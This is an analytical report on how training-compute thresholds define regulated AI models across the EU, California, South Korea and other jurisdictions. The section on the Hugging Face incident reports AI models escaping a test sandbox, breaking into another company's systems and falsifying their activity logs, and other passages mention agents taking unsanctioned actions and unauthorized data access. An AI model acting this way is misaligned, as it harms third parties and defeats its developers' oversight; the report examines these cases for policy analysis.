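A developer can also increase a model's total parameter count without changing the computation per token. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean model A.X K2 selects from 256 experts, or groups of parameters, for each token, compared with 192 in its predecessor, but still has 33 billion active parameters. Training the two models on the same number of tokens would take roughly the same compute.

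Counting total instead of active parameters can put a model on the wrong side of both the European and American thresholds. Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If it had trained on the same amount of data as Kimi K2, its pre-training would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP counting only active parameters, slightly below the European systemic-risk threshold. Counting all parameters would give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold for a frontier model.

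### The European one-third rule

Companies often build on models that others have trained. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Under the AI Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes responsible for the new model.

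The Commission's answer is that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses a compute threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines also provide fixed values for a company that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it:

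| What the company knows about the original | Computation above which the company becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training compute, or enough to estimate it | One-third of the original's training compute |
| Only that it is a systemic-risk model | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The first threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If a company updates the whole model in the usual way, using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as many tokens.

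Suppose two companies modify Kimi K2, whose pre-training took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third threshold is then about 10^24 FLOP. The first company trains the model on another trillion tokens of legal documents, which takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6 percent of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. The second trains it on six trillion tokens in several new languages, which takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39 percent, so it becomes a provider if it puts the result on the EU market.

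The second company's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only its own changes. If the original had been a systemic-risk model, the modified version would be presumed to be one too, and the company would also have that tier's duties.

The fixed values are usually much stricter than the one-third rule. If Moonshot AI had kept its figures secret and nobody could estimate them, the threshold for modifying Kimi K2 would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^24, and the first company would also be a provider. A modifier's duties can therefore depend on what another company publishes.

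The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But some companies now use far more. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, refers to a disclosed compute split of one-quarter to three-quarters for Composer, apparently between the original model and Cursor's own training. Depending on which share was Cursor's, its training would have used either three times as much compute as the original model or a third as much, which is the threshold. These figures are rounded and come from a secondary source, but they suggest that the rule may already matter for commercial products.

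The rule also seems to leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The modified model's cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25, because the Commission counts the compute behind the parameters a developer starts from. But the second company has added only 22 percent of the original compute, so the one-third rule does not make it a provider, and the first company did not make the change. On this reading, neither has to notify the Commission, though the first company would have had to if it had done all the training itself.

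A more basic objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. A short fine-tuning run that removes safeguards could make the model far more dangerous while using well under a third of the original compute. The Commission calls the rule indicative, so it could still argue that such a change was significant, but the guidelines give no example of this.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them a copy of its parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and who controls the parameters may be an important factor.

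### Fine-tuning in California's vetoed and enacted bills

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold for modifications. In the text archived by AGORA, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning became a developer with its own duties. Otherwise, the result was generally a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that its derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

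SB 1047 would have transferred responsibility at a lower amount of compute than the European rule, at least when the cost condition was also met. A covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train, so the European threshold, a third of the original model's compute, would always have been more than 3.3 × 10^25, while California's was fixed at 3 × 10^25. The gap would have widened as models grew. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the European threshold is about 3.3 × 10^26, 11 times California's figure.

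The bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $70,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless it qualified in some other way, such as by being combined with other software. This gap was probably a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning is the most common kind and the bill was clearly meant to address people removing safeguards.

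SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications and no category for derivatives. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Curl (2025) asks whether a company that fine-tunes an openly available model must count the original training compute. Curl thinks the law's text seems to require this, but finds problems with either answer.

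If the compute used to train the original model counts, a company that modifies the model may not be able to find out whether it has a frontier model. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute behind its Qwen models. The law might also cover companies that legislators were not thinking of. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively, so if it fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. If the original model's compute does not count, companies such as Cursor could offer products with capabilities near the frontier and have few duties under the law.

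Airbnb has a good defense in the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. On the most natural reading, Airbnb would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself. Curl's reading is still possible because the total in the same definition includes the original training run, and the definition doesn't specify who must have carried out that run. The definitions in New York and Illinois are nearly identical, so officials there face the same question.

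Curl suggests a compromise in which a model's compute total would include all earlier training, but only companies with a substantial AI development business could be frontier developers. This would exclude Airbnb, though officials would then have to decide what counts as substantial. Curl writes that California's Department of Technology can update the definition, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

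For now, this problem affects few companies, because the original model would usually need to have been trained with close to 10^26 operations. Kimi K2's pre-training used about 3 percent of that. The problem will become more pressing if developers release larger models that anyone can download and modify.

### Distillation and compression

Distillation can give a small model abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. The small model, called the student, learns to reproduce the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher, or the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token.

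Neither law clearly adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The Commission explicitly excludes it. SB 53 does not mention distillation, and its wording covers only the model's own training run and later changes to it. New York's legislature removed a clause from the original RAISE Act that would have covered some distilled models directly.

The Commission counts some of the compute used to produce synthetic training data. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. If that data is private, Inkling's cumulative total should include the operations used to generate it, but not those used to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so generating a trillion tokens would take about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2 percent of the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2.

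Training a dense student model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If its teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the student's own training used less than 1 percent as much compute. If a different company makes the student, the student is a general-purpose model under the European rules but is not presumed to pose systemic risk, and the company is not a frontier developer in California. The one-third rule probably does not apply, because the company has trained a separate model instead of modifying the teacher.

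The rule is less clear when one company makes both models. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart.

But a student may have its own large pre-training run, which would normally make it a separate model. The exclusion for teachers would then apply, even if the same company trained both models. The Commission has not explained how much of the training must be new before the student counts as a separate model.

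Compression is simpler because it changes an existing model instead of training a new one. Quantization, for example, stores the same parameters less precisely and needs little or no further training. Under SB 53, the original training run still counts, so a compressed frontier model probably remains a frontier model. A company that compresses someone else's model uses far less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the European rule.

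Two small models with similar abilities can thus have different legal status depending on how their developer made them. SB 53 probably still applies to a model made by cutting down a frontier model, but probably not to a new model of the same size trained on the frontier model's answers.

Curl recommends considering the teacher's compute when deciding whether a student is a frontier model. This would close the gap, but it would be hard to apply to a student with several teachers, or to one that learned from public text written partly by other models. The teacher's full compute is also a poor measure of what the student learned from it. A company that used a frontier model to write a few thousand examples would have to add as much compute to its student's total as a company that copied the model's abilities much more thoroughly.

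A developer could also keep a large teacher private and sell only the student. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes this possibility to the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos. Under SB 53, a company that did this would still be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a release report for either model. In the EU, the Commission might argue that the teacher is on the market because the company needs it to provide a product to others.

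### Who checks the figures

Only the developer has all the information needed to count a model's training compute, and companies report their own figures. A provider in the EU must give the Commission an estimate if its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but nobody has to confirm a company's conclusion that its model stays below that threshold. California does not require developers to report a compute figure. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending new definitions, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

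Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a declared figure from finding training runs that a company has not declared. To check a declared figure, a regulator could compare the two methods of estimation. Kimi K2's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, assuming the speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilization that the Commission uses in an example. A company that reported this total but had used 10 million chip-hours would need to explain the difference. For finding undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large groups of chips and protecting employees who report violations.

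*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 technical mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips. The ratings are one researcher's judgments based on published work, not the result of tests or a survey of experts. The mechanisms most relevant to checking a compute total include the following:

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
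| Cloud providers' billing records | Type of chip and hours used | Miss a company's own data centers and work split between providers | Available now |
| Programs that recognize training from its pattern of computing | Whether a customer is training AI | Not systematically tested against people trying to hide it | Available now if customers cooperate |
| Electricity use | That a large amount of computing is taking place | Cannot distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation | Available now as a rough check |
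| Inspection of data centers | What equipment is on site | Needs many staff and cannot be continuous | Available now |
| Secure counters on chips | Number of operations performed | No working prototype | Needs research |
| Cryptographic records of training | That a particular training process produced a particular model | No practical system for the largest runs | Needs research |

Billing records are probably the most useful of these at present, because they can set an upper limit on training compute even if the regulator doesn't know how fully the chips were used. At full speed, 1.7 million H100 hours amount to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that used no more hours than that could not have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP on those chips.

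However, a regulator cannot tell from the records which computation belongs in the total. Training, failed experiments and tests all use chip-hours, but the Commission counts only some of this work. In one set of experiments, programs recognized training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but recognizing training does not show which model it was for. A regulator would still need the developer's internal records to apply the counting rules.

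A company could also hide a large training run by dividing it into smaller ones. The paper cites an analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the training as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. If they had spread the jobs across several cloud providers, no provider would have seen the total. Detecting this would require providers to share information about their customers.

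More direct measurement is years away. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Another approach is to save copies of the model during training, along with a record of the data used, so that an inspector could rerun parts of the training and compare the results. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance mechanisms on chips, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

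## One model under several countries' laws

The same compute total can put a model in a regulated category in one country and in no category in another. South Korea has adopted the American figure of 10^26 operations and added two conditions. China and the United Kingdom have no compute threshold, and most other countries have not defined general-purpose AI in binding law.

### South Korea's three conditions

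South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 of the act puts safety duties on developers of what Korean officials call "high-performance AI". 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article for the news site ZDNet Korea, lists the decree's conditions. A system has to meet all of them:

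- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists the same conditions but gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which must be a slip because the condition concerns a cumulative total. Korean officials took the American threshold into account when they chose the figure, so a stopgap figure from President Biden's 2023 order now helps determine which models South Korea regulates.

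One source, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, contradicts this account. It reports that the final decree left out the planned safety provisions and mainly sets dates, but it cites the decree's supplementary provisions and may have summarized only those. 김, writing ten months later, treats the conditions as law. Schwab and colleagues, who worked from official texts, list the decree among the binding instruments that define this kind of AI.

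The two extra conditions can only narrow the category. The requirement for the most advanced technology is relative, so a Korean high-performance system could lose that status as it ages, while a Californian frontier model cannot. It is unclear how the ministry in charge would decide that a system is no longer advanced enough, or that its possible effects are too minor.

The developer that trained the system must run a risk management program throughout the system's life and update its record of risks every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess those risks. The developer must report a safety incident to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours of learning about it. These duties apply regardless of revenue, which matters only for foreign companies without a Korean address. Those companies must appoint a local representative if, for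 example, they earn more than 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services.

Another company can become responsible by substantially modifying the system. Eichen's examples include retraining at least a third of the parameters (the text has "retaining", presumably a misprint). The European rule also uses one-third, but of the original training compute. A company that fine-tunes every parameter on a few thousand examples would exceed the Korean figure but fall well short of the European one, because it would use far less than 1 percent of the original compute. Korean guidelines also count fine-tuning that changes a system's risk profile, so a short run that removes safeguards could transfer responsibility in Korea. The European guidelines do not clearly provide for this.

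When Korea's act took effect, the government believed that no existing model met the conditions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Some models may meet them now, since a handful had passed 10^26 operations by mid-2026, according to Crowell & Moring, and a new model of that size is likely to use advanced technology. Slashdot and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* both contrast Korea's technical threshold with a European approach based on how people use AI. This is fair for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but its rules on general-purpose models also rely on compute.

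### Countries without a compute threshold

China's main rules on chatbots and similar tools, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, date from 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures have no size criterion, so they cover a public chatbot with one billion parameters but not a very large model that a company uses only internally.

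The United Kingdom has no statutory definition of frontier or general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues found six British definitions, all in guidance or other non-binding documents. British policy relies more on public bodies that study AI than on duties for developers. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and in July 2026 it reported 19 cases in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action during its tests. But Schwab and colleagues note that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample have the power to act on their findings.

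Australia plans to go further with a law that would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the law on November 10, 2026. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government also released a review of AI cyber breaches that day. The government had commissioned the review after an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

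The Australian government describes frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It has not yet set detailed criteria or a date for the bill. The description has no numerical threshold, so it is as open to argument as the one in the Seoul commitments.

### Size and rank in export controls

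The United States also used a threshold of 10^26 training operations in its export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of AI chips and models. A company would have needed a license to export a model's parameters if training had taken at least 10^26 operations and the parameters were not public. The rule made exceptions for companies from certain allied countries and for closed models less capable than the best openly available one, so fewer models would have needed a license as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

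China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalog of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. These criteria concern the training data and the users, not the model's size.

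China's draft export controls also appear to consider how a model ranks against others, judging by the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A ranking test would cover an efficient model that scored well with little compute, but whether a Chinese developer needed an export license could then depend on what its competitors had released. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would not restrict foreigners' access to a model through a website, app or programming interface, so a company that keeps its model in China and sells access to it online would be largely unaffected.

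### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues call their twenty jurisdictions "middle powers", because they have no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies sell and use AI. The researchers tested each definition of general-purpose AI they found against six dimensions:

1. large scale, measured in parameters or training compute
2. the ability to perform a variety of tasks
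3. training on vast amounts of unlabeled data
4. use as a foundation for other AI systems
5. advanced performance compared with the state of the art
6. potentially high impact, because of market reach and risk

Five researchers searched official sources between June 8 and July 30, 2026, and took definitions only from the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded that a country had no rule in an area only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the results. None of the researchers was proficient in Korean, German, Arabic or Hebrew, so they used AI-assisted translation for those languages.

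Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Only the European Union, South Korea, Australia and Brazil had a definition in binding law. Australia's is in an online safety standard for internet services, and Brazil's is in a resolution about the courts' own use of AI. Only the EU and South Korea had binding rules in force that required model developers across the economy to assess systemic risks.

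The EU and South Korea were also the only two that used capability triggers, such as compute thresholds, or let officials designate a model. The other fifteen relied on a written description, a type of content or both. Just over two-thirds of the 52 definitions in the study did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen matched none of the six dimensions because they defined generative AI by what it produces, so they cover simple image generators as well as the most capable chatbots.

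Only the EU's definitions covered all six dimensions. This result is less significant because the researchers had based their framework partly on the AI Act.

### Four models in three places

The table below classifies four hypothetical models under the laws of the EU, California and South Korea. Each model is new, writes text and can do a wide range of tasks. Its developer is independent, trained it from scratch and sells it in all three places. The figures include all the compute that each law counts.

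| Model | European Union | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 3 × 10^23 FLOP, sold as "small" | General-purpose model | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
| (b) 3 × 10^24 FLOP | General-purpose model | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
| (c) 4 × 10^25 FLOP, from a company with $2 billion in revenue | Presumed systemic-risk model | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
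| (d) 2 × 10^26 FLOP, from a start-up with $50 million in revenue | Presumed systemic-risk model | Frontier model, but the developer is not "large" | High-performance AI if it meets the other two conditions |

Like the three-billion-parameter model described earlier, model (a) is subject to the basic European duties even if its developer sells it as small. It would need more than 300 times as much compute to reach the threshold in California or South Korea.

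Model (b) took ten times as much compute as (a), about the amount used to pre-train Kimi K2, but its legal position is the same. It could enter the EU's upper tier only if it matched the most advanced models or the Commission designated it.

The classifications differ most for model (c). It has four times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the company has the duties of the EU's upper tier unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not match the most advanced models. The model's compute is 40 percent of California's threshold, and the company's $2 billion in revenue makes no difference there because it has not trained a frontier model. South Korea's safety duties do not apply either. Schwab and colleagues report a power to designate models there, but 김 and Eichen both describe the compute threshold as a condition every system must meet.

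Model (d) is above every threshold in the table, but in California the start-up that developed it has only the basic duties of a frontier developer, because its revenue is a tenth of the amount that would make it "large". The AI Act and the Korean decree have no such revenue test, so the start-up has the full systemic-risk duties in Europe and probably the full safety duties in South Korea.

Some rules apply to all four models whatever their size. In South Korea, a company that offers a generative AI service must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label the output. China's 2023 measures would apply if the developers offered the models to the public there. By contrast, the American export rule would have affected only (d), and only if the start-up kept the parameters private.

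### How much the strictest rule settles

Europe has the lowest thresholds, so a company that sells all four models everywhere must meet the European rules for each of them. Some differences in the table therefore matter little. For example, if the developer of model (c) tests it for dangerous abilities and improves its safeguards to satisfy the Commission, people in California and South Korea benefit too, as long as they get the same version.

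The required work also overlaps. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the European code of practice and the Seoul commitments. All nine call for companies to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. A company that has done this work for one government can reuse most of it for another.

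Researchers disagree about how far European rules spread in this way. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe, because building the model is the expensive part and keeping two sets of documents costs little. Under data protection law, by contrast, companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the European code already apply to the model itself, and that customizing models for each market costs enough to make the code a worldwide baseline for its signatories.

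Each argument is plausible for different duties. A company can easily limit a risk report to one market, while a model trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon will refuse them everywhere. But a company can also treat markets differently without retraining the model, for instance by adding filters only to its European service.

The European rules also have much less influence on a company that does not sell in Europe. If the developer of model (c) sold it only in California and South Korea, it would have none of the safety duties in SB 53 or the Korean act. This gap, the most important in the table, affects any developer whose largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, whether the company stays out of Europe for commercial reasons or to avoid the law.

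Even when a company sells in Europe, other governments and the public may not get the information it produces for regulators there. The developer of model (c) would have to document its risk assessment for the Commission, but SB 53 would not require it to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California. SB 53 also would not protect an employee in San Francisco who warned the authorities about the model, although it would protect the start-up's employees because their company is a frontier developer.

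No jurisdiction is strictest on every point. South Korea's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than New York's 72 hours or California's usual 15 days. Illinois requires independent audits, though only of large frontier developers. The EU covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the state laws concentrate on mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A company operating in all these places has to combine their requirements, which is more work than following the European rules alone.

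Penalties affect which rules a company takes most seriously. For the start-up with model (d), the maximum European fine of €15 million is about a third of its annual revenue. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for a developer of its size. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry has promised not to impose fines during the first year, but it can still order companies to correct violations.

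Suppose a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that could only do biology. The European systemic-risk duties and SB 53's release duties would not apply, because the model is not general. None of the Korean definitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded requires a model to perform a variety of tasks. If the biology model used the most advanced technology and could cause widespread harm, South Korea, which has the smallest fine, would be the only one of the three to impose these safety duties, reversing the usual order.

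## Capable models that fall below the compute line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, but they were not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which reserve the term for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

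McCandlish did not name the models, give a compute total for any of them or explain how Anthropic had counted. Without totals, outsiders can't tell a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, from one at 10^25. The counting method matters because a company could report a total below the threshold for a model that is above it by leaving out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts.

"Most" also suggests that at least one Claude model did cross the threshold. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and will remain one. But this status adds few duties for the company's other models. The release report, the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and the incident reports all concern frontier models. The main exception is the protection for employees, which also covers warnings about a frontier developer's smaller models. Anthropic publishes safety reports with its major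 releases anyway, but it could stop doing so for models below 10^26 without breaking the release rule.

The disclosure matters less in Europe, because a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is at five times the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited estimates in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that only a few models exceeded the American threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They predicted that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. Anthropic may have crossed it with one or two models, but it evidently did not need that much compute for most of its releases.

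There was already a sign in 2025 that newer models would not always be larger. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training.

Fortune's headline on the Chinese model Kimi K3 placed it in "Fable-level territory", a reference to Anthropic's Claude Fable. To reach the American threshold in pre-training alone, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2. Its pre-training compute was therefore very probably below the threshold, though reinforcement learning and other later training would add to the total.

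Singer and Phillips-Robins use DeepSeek's models to illustrate a different problem, which is weak resistance to attack. The models they discuss were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to jailbreak (get past their safeguards) or hijack (make an agent follow an outsider's instructions) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. How well a model resists these attacks depends largely on how its developer trained it to behave, so a compute threshold would be a poor guide to this even if it ranked models perfectly by ability.

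The evidence suggests that a model can now be among the best in the world without reaching the training compute at which the three state laws apply, which is awkward for those laws. Compute still matters, though. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is enormous, and few organizations could pay for it.

### Which part of SB 53 excluded the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. California's first law on frontier models had been in force for nearly seven months, but state officials decided that it did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The evidence suggests that a part of the law other than the compute threshold explains this decision.

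At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He may have meant the size of the model or the seriousness of the incident. The second seems more likely, because a spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Neither Snow nor the spokesperson mentioned training compute in these remarks.

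SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident". The definition, which New York and Illinois also use, has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. The least serious harm that qualifies is bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. The fourth category doesn't require harm, but it has several conditions:

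- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.
- The way it does so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have met some of these conditions but doubted that they had met all of them. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organization METR reported that the models had falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes the evidence of deception considerably stronger.

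The second condition can be read in two ways. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to test whether the models would deceive the company.

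That leaves the third condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. The hack did limited financial damage, and OpenAI could argue that it fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that SB 53 defines as a catastrophic risk. The state could have argued that models able to break out of a test and into another company's systems had demonstrated this kind of risk. It chose not to, and no court has decided the point.

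The compute threshold could have been a second obstacle, because the fourth category covers only deception by "a frontier model". The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either. If one of them was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the fourth category could not apply to its conduct, however deceptive or dangerous, but there is no public evidence that either was.

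Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 but also required a training cost of more than $100 million, so its definition of a covered model was narrower. If Wiener is right, the models were above the compute threshold, and SB 53 failed to cover the hack because of how it defines an incident.

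The evidence suggests that the incident definition, as the state itself reads it, was enough to exclude the hack. The role of the compute threshold is unknown, but lowering it to 10^25 would not have changed the result.

European law has a similar weakness. The AI Act lists four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, only the last could plausibly fit the Hugging Face hack. Legislators wrote the list for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. Europe's lower compute threshold would not help if the incident didn't qualify.

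OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). This would address incidents like the one in July. But unless the definition of "frontier model" also changes, the amendment would not apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, such as most of the Claude models released in 2026.

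OpenAI had no reporting duty, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in November, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

### California's report of November 2026

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. It could also limit AI systems that design their own successors.

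The announcement describes the baseline standards as ones that "all AI companies must follow" and does not mention the 10^26 threshold. Taken literally, this would make the threshold irrelevant to those standards, because even a company that had never trained a frontier model would have to follow them. But legislators would still have to define "AI company", and they could easily reuse the definitions in SB 53. The recommendation on incidents is clearer, since a wider definition would directly address the reason the hack went unreported.

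*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, also calls for fuller incident reporting. It treats the question of which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the choices California still has to make.

### Better algorithms

A compute threshold becomes less meaningful as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute by improving the model's architecture, training procedure and choice of data. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned in its 2025 comments on California's draft report on frontier AI that models below a threshold might come to deserve regulation because of better algorithms, distillation and inference compute.

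The best-known estimate of the rate of improvement comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, all measuring how well a model predicted standard collections of text. They then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of greater compute from that of better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

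Mertens and colleagues studied later models and used a test of knowledge and reasoning instead of text prediction. They found that late-2024 performance would have taken 7.5 times more compute in early 2023, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved every seven or eight months. The two studies used different data and measured different things, so their agreement is reassuring.

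Thirty-eight months passed between October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the figure of 10^26, and December 2026. If compute requirements halved every eight months throughout, the ability that 10^26 operations would have bought at the start would now take:

10^26 ÷ 2^(38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

This estimate is less than 4 percent of the American threshold and is even below the European threshold for systemic-risk models. It is very uncertain, ranging from about 5 × 10^23 with a halving time of five months to about 1.5 × 10^25 with a halving time of 14 months. It also extends a trend measured on older models. But even the slowest rate implies that the states' threshold now corresponds to a much more capable model than it did when the federal government chose it.

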